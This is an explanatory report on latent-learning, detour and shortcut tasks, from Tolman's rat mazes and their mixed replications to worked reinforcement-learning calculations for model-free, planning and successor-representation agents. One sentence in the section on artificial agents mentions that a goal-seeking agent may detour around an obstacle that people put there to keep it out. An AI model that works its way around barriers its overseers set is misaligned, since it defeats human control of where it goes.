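# Latent learning, detour and shortcut tasks as tests of goal-directed control in artificial agents

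## What are latent-learning, detour and shortcut tasks, and what question do they ask?

Latent-learning, detour and shortcut tasks are experiments on how an animal or a machine finds its way to a goal. All three come from the psychology of the 1920s to the 1940s, especially Edward Tolman's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, where students ran hungry rats through mazes. In a latent-learning task, the animal explores a maze that holds no reward, and the experimenter later adds food to test whether the animal learned anything useful while exploring. In a detour task, the experimenter blocks a familiar route and the animal must reach the goal another way. In a shortcut task, a shorter route becomes available, which counts as a novel shortcut only if the animal has never used or seen it.

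Researchers now set the same tasks to artificial agents, which are computer programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions. Some studies compare animals and programs directly. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* compares nine rats, eighteen people (in a virtual version) and a set of learning programs on the same 25 layouts of a maze built from a 10-by-10 grid of removable sections. Removing sections forced detours, and adding sections created shortcuts.

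When a rat or a program reaches the goal, the experimenters want to know whether it chose its path because it expected the path to lead there, or whether each junction triggered the turn that past training had attached to it.

### Tolman and Hull

Everyone in the original dispute agreed that rats learn mazes, since with practice they make fewer wrong turns and take less time. They disagreed about what changes inside the rat. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, treat this dispute as the starting point of modern research on decision making.

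Stimulus-response theorists held that learning strengthens connections between what an animal senses and what it does. Clark Hull, at Yale, worked out the fullest version. On his theory, the probability of a response depends on drive, such as hunger, and on habit strength, which measures how readily a given stimulus sets off a given response. For example, when a hungry rat hears a tone, presses a lever and eats, the reduction in hunger strengthens the link between tone and press. After enough repetitions, the tone sets off the press automatically, even in a rat that is barely hungry. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Hull aimed to calculate the exact probability of each response on each learning trial. Words like "purpose" and "expectation" had no place in such a science. To guard against them, Hull recommended thinking of an animal as "a completely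 self-maintaining robot", as Goodman (2021) recounts in *Place vs. Response Learning*.

In its simplest form, the theory explains a rat's path through a maze as a chain of turns. The sight and feel of the first junction trigger a right turn, those of the next trigger a left, and so on to the food. The food matters because it strengthened the chain on earlier days, and the rat need not have any representation of food ahead.

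Tolman thought that rats learn relations between the things they encounter, such as that a right turn here leads to one corner and a left turn there leads to the food box. From these relations they form expectations, which they can use to work out what to do. Tolman's 1948 paper, "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", gave the idea its lasting name. In it, Tolman compared the brain to a map room, where incoming signals are worked up into a tentative map of the surroundings. Stimulus-response theorists, Tolman wrote, pictured a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. Tolman's map could be a narrow strip, useful for little more than one route, or broad enough to remain useful when the starting point or the layout changed.

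Later psychologists have often read Tolman's 1948 paper as his break with behaviourism, the school that confined psychology to observable behaviour. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, disagrees and reads it as part of a continuing argument among behaviourists, which seems a useful corrective. In this report, a cognitive map is an internal representation of how places relate to each other, which an agent can use for goals and routes it has not yet practised. The definition doesn't imply consciousness or anything like a picture in the head.

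Watching rats learn an ordinary maze would not settle the matter, because both accounts predict the same behaviour. In a maze with one start and one goal, a rat can succeed by memorising a path or a sequence of body turns, as Wijnen, Genzel and van der Meij (2024) point out in *Rodent maze studies*. A rat with an excellent map would also succeed, and its runs would look the same.

A plus-shaped maze illustrates the difficulty. Every day the rat starts from the north arm and turns right at the centre to find food in the west arm. It may have learned to turn right or to go to the place where the food is, and its behaviour in training is the same either way. To tell which, the experimenter starts it from the south arm. A rat that learned the turn will now go right, into the east arm, while a rat that learned the place will go left, into the west arm. Goodman reports that psychologists found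 both results in tests of this kind, depending on factors such as the length of training and what the animal could see from the maze. Long training on one task can also shift a rat from using a map to repeating turns, so the same rat may fit Tolman's account early in training and Hull's later.

In all three of Tolman's tasks, the experimenter lets the animal learn under one set of conditions and then changes something, so that an animal repeating a chain of trained turns would behave differently from one using a map.

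### A maze without food

Hugh Blodgett, one of Tolman's students, published the first latent-learning experiment in 1929. He used a maze of six units, each with a true path and a blind alley, and counted an error whenever a rat entered a blind alley. Every rat was hungry and ran one trial a day. A control group found food at the end of the maze on every trial. A second group found food there only from the seventh day on, and a third group only from the third day on. On days without food in the maze, the rats ate in their home cages some time after the run.

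As long as the maze held no food, the errors of the second and third groups hardly fell. The day after they found food just once, their errors dropped steeply. Blodgett argued that the rats had been learning the blind alleys all along but had had no reason to avoid them, and called this latent learning.

Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a longer maze of fourteen T-shaped junctions. They again used hungry rats and ran one trial a day, over 17 days. Most textbooks reproduce their version.

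| Group | Food in the goal box | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always rewarded | Every day | Fell steadily |
| Never rewarded | Never | Fell a little |
| Rewarded late | From day 11 | Fell a little until day 11, then sharply on day 12 |

On day 11 the late-rewarded rats ran the maze before they knew that it contained food, so the discovery could not affect their errors until day 12. By then they had eaten in the goal box exactly once. If reward is what builds the connections, that meal should have improved their performance roughly as much as one meal improved that of the always-rewarded rats at the start of training. That improvement was modest, so the late-rewarded rats should have needed many more days to catch up. Instead, Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the original data, shows that they did as well on day 12 as the rats that had eaten there every day.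 Ormrod (2008) reads the curves as showing that they did slightly better.

So a single reward changed the rats' behaviour far more than it could have changed what they knew. This is strong evidence against the view that a rat learns a turn only when food follows it, but weaker evidence against more flexible stimulus-response theories. The never-rewarded rats also improved slightly, as the curves in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* show, and a critic can ask whether something other than food was rewarding them, such as the trip back to the home cage. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found two persistent errors, the claims that the experiments proved beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement and that behavioural theories could not explain the results. A map is one explanation of what Blodgett's rats did, but the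 experiment does not rule out other explanations.

Latent learning means learning something that brings no reward at the time and shows in behaviour only when a later goal makes it useful. It can happen while an animal is earning a different reward, not only in an empty maze. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which thirsty rats pressed a lever, some for plain water and some for salty water, when they had no use for the salt. Later the experimenters deprived the rats of salt and gave them the lever again, but it now delivered nothing. The rats that had once earned salty water pressed harder than the others, so they had evidently learned something about the salt while working for water.

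### A maze with a block in it

In the same period, Tolman and Honzik built a second maze to test whether rats could foresee the consequences of a blocked path. Three routes led from the start to the food. Path 1 was the shortest. Path 2 was longer and rejoined Path 1 before the food box, so the two shared a final stretch. Path 3 was the longest and bypassed that stretch.

Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, re-created the experiment with simulated rats. On the first day, each rat made one forced run down each path and then nine free runs, by the end of which it preferred Path 1. For the next thirteen days, ten runs out of twelve had a block on Path 1 before the point where Path 2 rejoined it (block A). The rat ran up to the block, turned back to the first junction and chose between the other two paths.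 The rats came to prefer Path 2, which was the better choice. On the fifteenth day, the experimenters moved the block forward, onto the stretch that Paths 1 and 2 share (block B).

In recent training, the rat has taken Path 2 whenever Path 1 was closed, but Path 2 now leads to block B as well. A rat that has only learned to prefer the paths in order will turn back from the block and take Path 2, while one that knows where Path 2 comes out will skip it and take Path 3, even though Path 3 has been its last choice for two weeks. Tolman and Honzik reported that their rats took Path 3, and they called this insight.

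The forty simulated rats also chose Path 3 significantly more often than Path 2, and the cause is known because Martinet and colleagues built them. As a simulated rat explored, its network stored which places led to which. To plan, the network sent a signal backwards from the goal through these links, and the signal weakened with each step. The rat then moved in the direction from which the strongest signal arrived. A block in the maze also blocked the signal, so the strongest signal to reach the junction came along the shortest path still open. Whether or not this is called insight, it needs a record of connections, a goal and a way of searching the connections for a path to the goal.

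It does not require knowledge of ground the rat has never covered. Path 3 was familiar from the first day, and only the reason to use it was new on the fifteenth day.

The shortcut test removes that familiarity. The experimenter teaches an animal a roundabout route to food, then closes the route and offers a choice of new paths, one of which points towards the food. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish reported in 1946 that many of their rats picked the direct path, but Duvelle and Grieves write in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* that this result replicates poorly.

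### Terms from reinforcement learning

Hull had formulas for predicting an animal's responses, but the mathematics that researchers now use to compare habits with maps came later. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can use rewards and punishments to learn which actions to take. Most of the artificial agents given these tests learned this way, so the field's terms are useful here.

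A state is the situation the agent is in, such as standing at the third junction of a maze. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and it moves the agent, possibly with some randomness, to another state. A reward is a number that measures how good or bad a state is at that moment. Rewards can depend on the agent's needs, since water is worth more to a thirsty rat. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows a given policy. For example, the last corridor before the food contains no reward, but it has a high value if the policy leads the agent to the food.

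An agent can arrive at its choices in two rather different ways. A model-free learner stores values or responses and corrects them by experience. After each step it compares what it predicted with what it got, together with what it now predicts for the rest of the journey, and adjusts the stored number a little. When the time comes to act, it looks the answer up. A cached response is an action, or a stored value for one, that past training laid down and that the agent uses without working out its consequences afresh. A model-based learner stores how the world changes: a left turn at the third junction leads to the fourth. It computes values from that knowledge when it needs them, by searching through possible sequences of actions. ("Model" here means a model of the world inside the learner. It has nothing to do with the custom of calling any trained neural network a model.)

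Looking up a stored value takes almost no computation, but the value reflects the world as it was during training, and only further experience can correct it. Searching ahead takes a lot of computation, and the amount grows quickly with the length of the search. But a model-based agent can change its plan as soon as it learns that a door is closed or a meal has spoiled.

Psychologists draw a related distinction between habit and goal-directed control. Dolan and Dayan call an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the agent wants that outcome at the moment of choice. In the standard test, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for a certain food, makes that food unpalatable away from the lever, and then returns the rat to the lever without providing any food. If the rat presses less, the food's current value was guiding its behavior, whereas if it presses as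 much as before, it was acting from habit.

Researchers naturally pair goal-directed control with model-based learning and habit with model-free learning, although Dolan and Dayan describe the two as ends of what is probably a spectrum. One experiment they review adapted Tolman and Honzik's design for people. Gläscher and colleagues first taught volunteers which choices led to which states, and only afterwards told them what the states were worth. The volunteers chose sensibly straight away, which they could have done only by using a model, because no choice had yet led to a reward that a model-free learner could have stored. But the model's influence on their choices then faded quickly, even though nothing had contradicted it.

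Maps also differ in what they store. A graph map stores which places connect to which, like a diagram of an underground railway. A passenger can use the diagram to plan a journey between any two stations and to replan when a line closes, but cannot tell from it that two stations on different lines are three minutes apart on foot. A metric map also stores distances and directions, so its user can infer possible connections that nobody has yet experienced. It is harder to build because, as Martinet and colleagues note, errors in estimating distances and angles can spoil it.

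The last few terms have no counterpart in the rat literature. Most present-day agents are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Learning in the weights happens during training, when an algorithm adjusts these numbers. But a network with some form of memory can also learn while its weights stay fixed. For example, it can find a dead end in a new maze, keep a trace of it in its memory or in the text it is processing, and avoid it next time. This is learning within an episode, which is one run of a task from beginning to end. Agents can acquire this skill through meta-training, which is training over many varied episodes, so that the weights store a way of learning each new maze rather than the layout of any one maze.

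Meta-training makes the phrase "without reward" ambiguous. An agent may explore a new maze without receiving any reward, remember the layout and later use it to reach a goal. Its learning within that episode was latent. But during training, the agent may have met thousands of mazes in which careful exploration eventually led to reward, and those rewards shaped the weights that now make it explore. Whether such an agent has passed Blodgett's test depends on whether one means learning within the episode or over the whole of training, and a claim that an agent "learned without reward" is unclear unless its author specifies which.

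### Why the question matters for artificial agents

Engineers have since built something like Hull's robot, and they face Tolman's question about it. A delivery robot that has learned to carry parcels from a loading bay to an office may be repeating trained responses or steering towards the office, and on ordinary days the parcels arrive either way. If someone closes a corridor, a robot with only cached responses drives up to the barrier and stays there, while one that plans goes round. If the office moves and someone updates the robot's instructions, the first robot may keep delivering to the old address, while the second will look for the new one. Neither kind is safer in general. Cached responses can continue long after they serve any purpose, but a simple obstacle may stop them. An agent that steers towards a goal will look for a detour around an obstacle, including one that people put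 there to keep it out. Anyone predicting how a trained system will behave in new circumstances therefore needs to know which kind it is, and they can't learn this from good performance in training alone.

### Three different abilities

The three tasks test different abilities, although writers often cite them together as evidence for cognitive maps. Latent learning tests whether an agent acquires knowledge without being rewarded for it. A detour tests whether it can replan using connections it already knows. A novel shortcut tests whether it can infer a connection it has never experienced.

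An agent can have any of these abilities and lack another. An agent with a complete graph map and a good search method will handle the blocked paths in Tolman and Honzik's maze, but it will have no grounds for choosing an untried path that happens to point at the food. Another agent might learn every corridor of a maze during rewarded runs and then plan detours well, but this wouldn't show whether it learns anything without reward. An agent that can only sense the direction of the goal and head straight for it may take a novel shortcut across open ground, then get stuck behind the first wall that requires it to move away from the goal temporarily.

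The shortcut test depends heavily on the path being novel. If the rat has walked the short path before, even once and in the other direction, or has seen along it from the far end, its graph map may already include the connection. Choosing the path would then require no more than a detour does, and the result would not show whether the rat knows distances and directions.

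## Did the animal experiments show that animals use maps?

The claim that animals have metric maps depends heavily on evidence that they take novel shortcuts. The best-known evidence is the 1946 experiment by Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish.

### The sunburst maze

Fifty-six female rats learned to cross a round table, enter a path straight ahead and follow it through a left turn and two right turns to a box of food. The room's only light, a desk lamp behind the food, shone down the last stretch of the path. By the day of the test, each rat had run the whole route five times.

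For the test, the experimenters removed the food box, blocked the old path a short way beyond the table and attached 18 new paths that fanned out from the table. Path 6 led very close to where the food had been. Each rat had one test of up to six minutes, and the experimenters recorded a choice only when the rat ran to the end of a path, 1.83 metres out. Of the 53 rats that chose, 19 (36%) took path 6. Nine took path 1, the next most popular, which was at the outer edge on the side of the food. Tolman and colleagues concluded that the rats that took path 6 had learned where the food was and had inferred the shortest way there.

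The scoring rule allowed a lot of trial and error. As Duvelle and Grieves point out, every rat tried the blocked path first, then circled the table and ventured onto more than one other path before settling on a path. The rats took about three and a half minutes on average. That seems slow for an animal whose map already shows the route, though caution in strange surroundings could also explain it.

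The six leftmost paths are a bigger worry. The room was too small for them to be full length, so the experimenters left them out of the results, apparently after the fact. If a rat ran down one of them, they recorded its next choice instead. Chance alone would put four or five rats on each of the remaining twelve paths, far fewer than the nineteen on path 6. But all the excluded paths led away from the food, so the rule replaced some wrong choices with choices on the side where the food had been. Four of the nine rats counted on path 1 got there on a second choice. It is unclear whether the rule also inflated the count for path 6.

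### Attempts to repeat it

Duvelle and Grieves collected 13 published studies of the sunburst maze, including the original, with 47 experiments in total on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. For each experiment, they simulated random choices a thousand times to see how popular a path could become by luck. They then classified the experiment by the kind of path its subjects chose most, provided that they chose it more often than chance would explain.

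| Most popular choice | Share of the 47 experiments |
|---|---|
| A path next to the old one | 32% |
| No path above chance | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| A path with no special feature | 13% |
| An outermost path | 6% |
| A path picked out by a light or similar cue | 6% |

If anything, these figures overstate the support for Tolman. Duvelle and Grieves counted an experiment as a success even when the shortcut tied with another kind of path, and they suspect that some failures were never published. None of the six studies from the twenty years after the original found a preference for the shortcut. The first success came from a group of four blind rats. Carolyn Harley reported another in 1979, when 12 of 17 rats took the shortcut in a small maze where it was also one of the two paths next to the old one. In Harley's next group only 15 of 34 took it, and most of the others took the path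 on the other side of the old one. Most of the remaining successes involved people.

The 17% is a share of experiments, and a group of four rats counts as much as a group of forty, so it does not give the chance that an individual rat will take a shortcut. Still, no later experiment has found a preference as strong and specific as the one in 1946.

The failed replications are much less famous than the original study. Duvelle and Grieves counted 191 citations for the 1946 paper and 70 for the most cited replication. In their 2024 review of rodent mazes, Wijnen and colleagues repeat Tolman's conclusion and list five later studies that used the maze, but don't mention that most of the five found no shortcutting.

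### Were the rats following the lamp?

An animal can reach a goal without a map by approaching a conspicuous object beside the goal, known as a beacon. The lamp in the sunburst maze is an obvious candidate for a beacon. Tolman and colleagues replied that the lamp's reflector hid its direct light from the test paths, and that rats drawn to the lamp should also have often chosen paths 5 and 7, which they did not.

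Later experimenters tested whether a lamp could guide the rats by placing lamps at different points around the maze. In close copies of the original apparatus, Gentry, Brown and Kaplan (1947) and Birch and Korn (1958) found that rats chose the paths towards a lamp no more often than chance. Gentry, Brown and Lee (1948) then built a circular version in which the old path left the table on the side opposite the food and the lamp. Most of their rats took a path next to the old one, which led directly away from both. So rats do not generally choose a path because it leads towards a lamp. But Tolman and colleagues never separated the lamp from the food, so we cannot rule out that it guided their nineteen.

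People seem to rely on the lamp more. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, put sixty volunteers into a virtual copy of the maze, with a picture of a packet of crisps as the goal. Each volunteer walked the old route seven times and then chose from the 18 new corridors. For twenty of them, a light hung near the goal in both training and test, and their median choice fell between paths 6 and 7, close to the shortcut. Another twenty had even lighting and no lamp, and their median choice was path 9, next to the blocked corridor. For the last twenty, the light moved to the opposite side before the test, and their median choice was also path 9.

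Wilson and Wilson conclude that the light mainly acted as a beacon. Their data only partly fit this, because people who were only following a beacon should have gone to path 14 when the light moved there. According to Duvelle and Grieves, Doner and colleagues found a stronger effect in 2023, with many people in their virtual mazes following a relocated light even when this took them away from the goal.

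Failing to take a shortcut is weak evidence that a navigator has no map. After the test, Wilson and Wilson returned the volunteers to the original maze and asked them to point to the goal, and later to draw a plan. The average pointing error was between 26 and 33 degrees, with no reliable difference between the groups, whereas random pointing would give an average error of 90 degrees. Most of the plans were also fairly accurate, but their quality did not predict which corridor a person had chosen. So most of the volunteers knew roughly how the maze was laid out, yet many had chosen a corridor that did not lead to the goal. They may not have used what they knew, or it may have been too imprecise to help, since the corridors were ten degrees apart and an error of thirty degrees amounts to three corridors.

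### Repeating a response

The most common result, choosing a path next to the old one, looks like a cached response. During training, the rat crosses the table and continues straight ahead. When it can no longer go straight, the paths on either side allow the most similar movement.

A good deal of evidence supports this account. By 1979 Harley had tested 126 intact rats, and more than 90% of them took one of the two adjacent paths, even though the maze was transparent. When Young and colleagues (1967) closed the adjacent paths, their rats shifted to the next nearest ones.

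David Olton suggested instead that an animal that finds its route blocked might try to rejoin it beyond the block. A graph map would support that plan. If this explanation is right, rats should prefer whichever adjacent path is more likely to meet the old route again. Duvelle and Grieves checked this across all the experiments and found no such preference, which counts in favour of the cached response.

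Training is only part of the cause, though. Rats that had never run the old route also tended to choose the paths beside it, but they stopped when the experimenters removed that route, while trained rats kept the preference. So something about the apparatus, perhaps a wall or a shadow, seems to attract rats to the middle paths at first, and training then strengthens the preference.

None of this explains the 1946 result, because Tolman's rats rarely chose the paths next to the old one.

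### Novelty, overtraining and smell

In nearly all these experiments, the new paths appeared only on the day of the test. A rat that meets a strange apparatus may explore it or freeze, and either way its choices don't show where it expects food. This could explain why many of the experiments found no preference. In one of Birch and Korn's experiments, 53% of the rats never chose a path, compared with about 5% of Tolman's (3 of 56). Tolman's rats had spent 18 days in another maze before the test, which probably made them calmer.

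Disorientation is a less likely explanation for the rats' failure to take the shortcut. Muir and Taube (2004) recorded head-direction cells, neurons that fire when the animal's head points a particular way, in four rats. The rats chose the shortcut first in only one of 16 tests and averaged 5.5 errors. Yet the directions the cells responded to shifted by less than one degree on average between training and test.

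The path in such a test must be new, because taking a familiar path is not evidence of inference. But a new path may change what the animal is trying to do.

Overtraining could also keep a rat from using a map it has, since long practice can lead it to repeat the same turns instead. Most later experimenters gave their rats more practice than the five runs used in 1946. Ritchie gave twenty runs, Harley about fifty, and Kendler and Gasser up to a hundred. But Gentry, Brown and Kaplan, and Birch and Korn, followed the original schedule and still found no shortcutting.

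Smell might have produced the original result. Tolman and colleagues rotated the table but left the paths in place, so later rats could have followed the scent of earlier ones. Several replications had the same weakness and found no preference for the shortcut, so scent trails alone are probably not enough to explain the result. Duvelle and Grieves suggest, while admitting that this is speculative, that the rats might have steered by their home cages. About a year later, in the same laboratory, Ritchie found that rats in a plus-shaped maze were doing this, using cages that stayed in one place in the room. When Ritchie removed the cages, the change in the rats' performance "was astounding". There is no record of whether any cages stood beyond path 6 in the 1946 experiment.

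No single account covers all the results, and the original result remains unexplained. Duvelle and Grieves seem right to conclude that the sunburst maze is a poor demonstration that animals use maps, while maintaining that other behavioural and neural evidence supports the idea. In Grieves and Dudchenko's 2013 experiment, rats failed to take a novel shortcut but could take one they had experienced before. This suggests that rats can use the connections in a graph map but have trouble inferring a connection they have never travelled.

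### Latent learning and detours

Latent learning has a better record. Thistlethwaite reviewed the field in 1951 and divided the experiments into four types, which Philip Jensen (1957) describes in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*. In two types, the experimenter adds food only after the rats have run through the empty maze, as Blodgett's did, or explored it freely for some hours. In most of these experiments, familiarity with the maze reduced later errors. In the other two types, the maze contains food or water that the rats do not need at the time, and the experimenter later makes them hungry or thirsty. Philip Jensen calls those results highly contradictory.

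Rats seem to need to move through a maze to learn it. In 1931 Haney left rats in a maze for 18 hours on each of four days, and they later made fewer errors than rats that had spent as long in a different maze. Karn and Porter found in 1946 that merely confining rats in the maze did not help them. Some experiments, by Reynolds in 1945 and by Meehl and MacCorquodale in 1949, failed to show latent learning. *The Neurobiology of Latent Learning in the Rat using Salt Appetite* (Stouffer, 2006) suggests that motivation may explain these failures. Blodgett's rats were both hungry and thirsty, and the wet mash they found met both needs, whereas the rats in the failed experiments were only hungry and found only food.

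It is harder to establish what the rats learn than whether they learn. Meehl and MacCorquodale used Hull's theory to explain why errors drop suddenly once food appears. Suppose that, before then, a rat has a habit strength of 0.5 for the correct turn and 0.4 for the blind alley. Hull multiplied habit strength by drive, so with a drive of 1 the two tendencies differ by only 0.1. If finding food causes the maze to arouse the rat, and drive rises to 5, the difference becomes 0.5. Errors then drop suddenly, although the rat has learned nothing new about the layout. This explanation requires the rat to slightly prefer the correct turns beforehand, which is consistent with the small improvement that Tolman and Honzik saw in their unrewarded rats.

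Philip Jensen tested another explanation that doesn't involve maps, that rats come to dislike dead ends because dead ends confine them. Rats that had explored a maze with dead ends for six hours did better, once food was present, than rats that had explored only a small practice maze. The advantage disappeared when the dead ends were closed off during exploration. There was also no advantage in a network of connected hexagons with many junctions but no dead ends, though a rat with a map should have benefited from knowing that network. The experiment suggests that much of the famous drop in errors could come from avoiding dead ends. It doesn't rule out maps, because the groups were small and a map may not help much in a network with many good routes.

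Brain studies also give reason not to treat latent learning as a single ability. The hippocampus is the brain structure researchers most often associate with cognitive maps. Stouffer describes work from the early 1980s in which rats with hippocampal damage still benefited from exploring a maze without reward, although they did worse overall than intact rats. In Stouffer's own task, thirsty rats drank salty water in one compartment and plain water in another. When Stouffer later deprived them of salt, they spent more time in the compartment where the salt had been. This learning did depend on a circuit through the hippocampus. Inferring a spatial map from latent learning alone is therefore a mistake, and *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* lists it as another textbook error.

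Duvelle and Grieves note that Ciancia (1991) raised concerns about the method of the 1930 blocked-path maze similar to those about the sunburst maze. Animals that meet an obstacle also usually keep close to it until they find a familiar path or can approach the goal directly, which is enough to solve many detours. Tolman and Honzik's design guards against this strategy by making the rat turn back and choose between known routes. But a single layout is limited evidence for a general claim, and the reconfigurable maze later run with rats, people and learning programs provides broader evidence.

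### Mice that cut across

The best recent evidence for shortcutting comes from an experiment in an open arena. Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, hid food in one of a hundred holes in a circular floor 120 centimetres across. They washed and rotated the floor between trials to keep the mice from navigating by scent trails or scratches.

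Mice that always entered from the same side learned the food's location well. They travelled about 18 times the direct distance to it on their first trial, but only 1.4 times by the fourteenth. When Xu and colleagues then moved the entrance, the mice ignored the shapes on the walls and ran to the spot at the same distance and angle from the new entrance as the food had been from the old one. They were evidently using path integration, keeping track of their position from their own movements. Mice that entered from a different side each time never learned where the food was, even though they could have used the wall shapes to find it.

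Xu and colleagues trained eight mice to find food at site A and, once they had learned this, at site B. In the final test, neither site held food. Five mice ran to B, found nothing and continued to A. Their runs from B to A were about as efficient as their practised runs from the entrance, although no mouse had found food by taking that route before.

A mouse could find the direction from B to A by subtracting vectors. If **a** is the displacement from the entrance to A and **b** is the displacement from the entrance to B, the displacement from B to A is **a** − **b**. For example, if A is 70 centimetres ahead of the entrance and 30 to the left, and B is 40 ahead and 30 to the right, a mouse at B should go 30 ahead and 60 to the left. This calculation requires distances and directions, so a mouse could not do it with a graph map that stored only the two practised routes.

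Three of the five mice had sometimes checked A on their way to B during training, so they had already run the shortcut from B to A in the opposite direction. The other two had no reported run along it in either direction, but two is a small number on which to base a claim about mice. A further group of eight makes the result more convincing. These mice learned both sites, then entered from the opposite side and went to where B, and then A, would have been relative to the new entrance, which hidden cues at the original sites cannot explain.

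Xu and colleagues describe the mice as having a cognitive map. This map is metric but limited in scope. Krishnan and Cowan (2024) stress in *Building a cognitive map through self-motion* that the mice could build it only when the starting point stayed fixed relative to the goal. Tolman's broad map was supposed to remain useful when the starting point changed.

### Rats as a standard for machines

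Researchers have since built a sunburst maze for a deep learning agent. If a program in such a maze takes the direct path nine times out of ten, it would be wrong to say that it navigates as rats do. Only about a third of the rats in the original experiment took that path, and in most later experiments rats showed no preference for it. The program may have a very good metric map, but the evidence for that has to come from tests of the program, because its resemblance to rats is mostly a resemblance to one unusual result. A program that tries the path next to the blocked one has done what rats most often do, so its failure to take the direct path does not show that it is worse than rats at the task.

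The comparison with rats is fairer for latent learning, provided that the engineer copies the better experiments. One program should explore the maze freely, while a matched program explores a different maze for just as long. Some of the mazes should have no dead ends, because a program that had only learned to avoid dead ends would otherwise appear to have learned the layout.

The disputes over the animal experiments also suggest controls for shortcut tests of artificial agents. Engineers should move any conspicuous object away from the goal, vary the starting point, and report the agent's first choices along with its final ones. They should also test an untrained agent on the same paths, in case the apparatus favours one of them. It is easier to check that a shortcut is new to a program than to a mouse, because a complete training log shows whether the program ever crossed the same ground,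 in either direction.

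## What should each kind of learner do in each task?

The learning rules of artificial agents are formulas, so we can work out beforehand what each kind of learner should do in each task. If a maze has only five places, we can do the calculations by hand.

The agent starts at S and can reach the goal, G, by two routes. The shorter route has corridors from S to A and from A to G. The longer one has corridors from S to B, from B to C and from C to G. Each corridor takes one step, and the agent can walk it in both directions. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering G, which ends the run, and no other reward.

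Later rewards count for less. The discount factor, γ, is 0.9 here, so each step of delay takes a tenth off a reward. If the agent chooses as well as possible from then on, taking action a in place s is worth

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the place the action leads to, and "max" picks out the best action available there. Going from A into G is worth 1. At S, turning towards A is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, and turning towards B is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.

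With enough rewarded practice, a learner that caches values and a learner that plans both arrive at values of 0.90 and 0.81, and both turn towards A on every run.

### Food appears in a familiar maze

Q-learning is the standard model-free rule. After each step, the agent moves its stored value part of the way towards what the step has just revealed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

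The learning rate, α, sets how far the value moves, and is 0.5 here. While the agent wanders at random with G empty, all the rewards are zero. The stored values also start at zero, so the term in brackets is zero at every step and the values never change, however long the agent explores. When food appears in G, the agent still rates both directions at zero and chooses at random.

After that it learns backwards from the goal. The first time it goes from A into G and finds food, the value of that last step rises to 0.5. The value of turning towards A at S stays at zero, because the agent made that turn before it found the food. On its next run through A, the value of turning towards A rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. In Tolman and Honzik's maze of fourteen junctions, a rat that learned this way and first found food on day 11 would do better on day 12 only at the last junction.

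Some model-free rules credit every turn of a successful run at once, so they could produce a sudden drop in errors after a single meal. But they would also produce that drop in rats that had found food from the start, and Tolman and Honzik did not see it in those rats.

A model-based planner records where each corridor leads as it wanders. Once it learns that G holds food, it can compute the value of each place by value iteration. It starts every value at zero, then repeatedly replaces each one with the highest sum of reward and discounted next value available from that place. On the first pass, A and C rise to 1. On the second, S and B rise to 0.9, and on the third nothing changes. From S, going towards A now has a value of 0.90 and going towards B has a value of 0.81, so the planner turns towards A even though it has never walked to food.

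This takes a lot of computation in large mazes. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) state in *Predictive representations* that the computation for one pass is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of places. With four actions and ten thousand places, one pass takes about 400 million operations.

Sutton designed Dyna, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, to learn from both real and imagined steps. In Dyna-Q, one version, the agent records what each real step led to, then draws steps from this record and applies the Q-learning rule to them as if they had just happened. Once the agent has learned that G holds food, replaying the step from A to G raises the value of that step, and replaying the step from S to A then raises the value of the turn at S. With enough replay, these values settle at 0.90 and 0.81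 respectively, without the agent moving.

Replay also speeds up ordinary learning. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a course handout, reprints an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook in which agents learn a maze of 47 places. Agents without replay needed about 25 runs to get close to the best route. Those with five replayed steps for each real step needed about five runs, and those with fifty needed three.

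### Storing a forecast of places

The successor representation is a compromise between caching and planning. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, started from the idea that two places should have similar representations if similar places tend to follow them. The agent stores a table, M, in which M(s, x) is the number of visits it can expect to make to x after leaving s, with later visits discounted, provided that it goes on behaving as it has so far. It separately stores w(x), the reward for entering x. The value of a place is then

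V(s) = sum over all x of M(s, x) × w(x), or V = Mw for short.

The agent can learn M with a rule much like Q-learning's. On moving from s to s′, it updates the entry for every place x:

M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α × (hit + γ × M(s′, x) − M(s, x))

where "hit" is 1 if s′ is x and 0 otherwise. Reward appears nowhere in this rule, so it works equally well in an empty maze. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, point out that researchers have mostly assumed, without testing it, that people learn their forecasts one step at a time like this.

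After a long random exploration, M approaches T(I − γT)⁻¹, where T holds the probability of moving from each place to each other place and I is the identity matrix. For a run starting at S, the expected discounted visits are 0.93 to S, 0.92 to A, 1.15 to B, 0.52 to C and 0.65 to G. The value for B is higher than for A because half of the agent's visits to A lead directly to G, which ends the run.

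When food appears in G, only w(G) has to change, from 0 to 1. The forecast of reaching G is 0.79 from A and 0.65 from B. Discounting these for the step from S gives ratings of 0.71 for turning towards A and 0.58 for B. The ratings are lower than the planner's 0.90 and 0.81 because the forecast is for an agent that keeps wandering at random. But they are in the right order, so the agent turns towards A on its first attempt.

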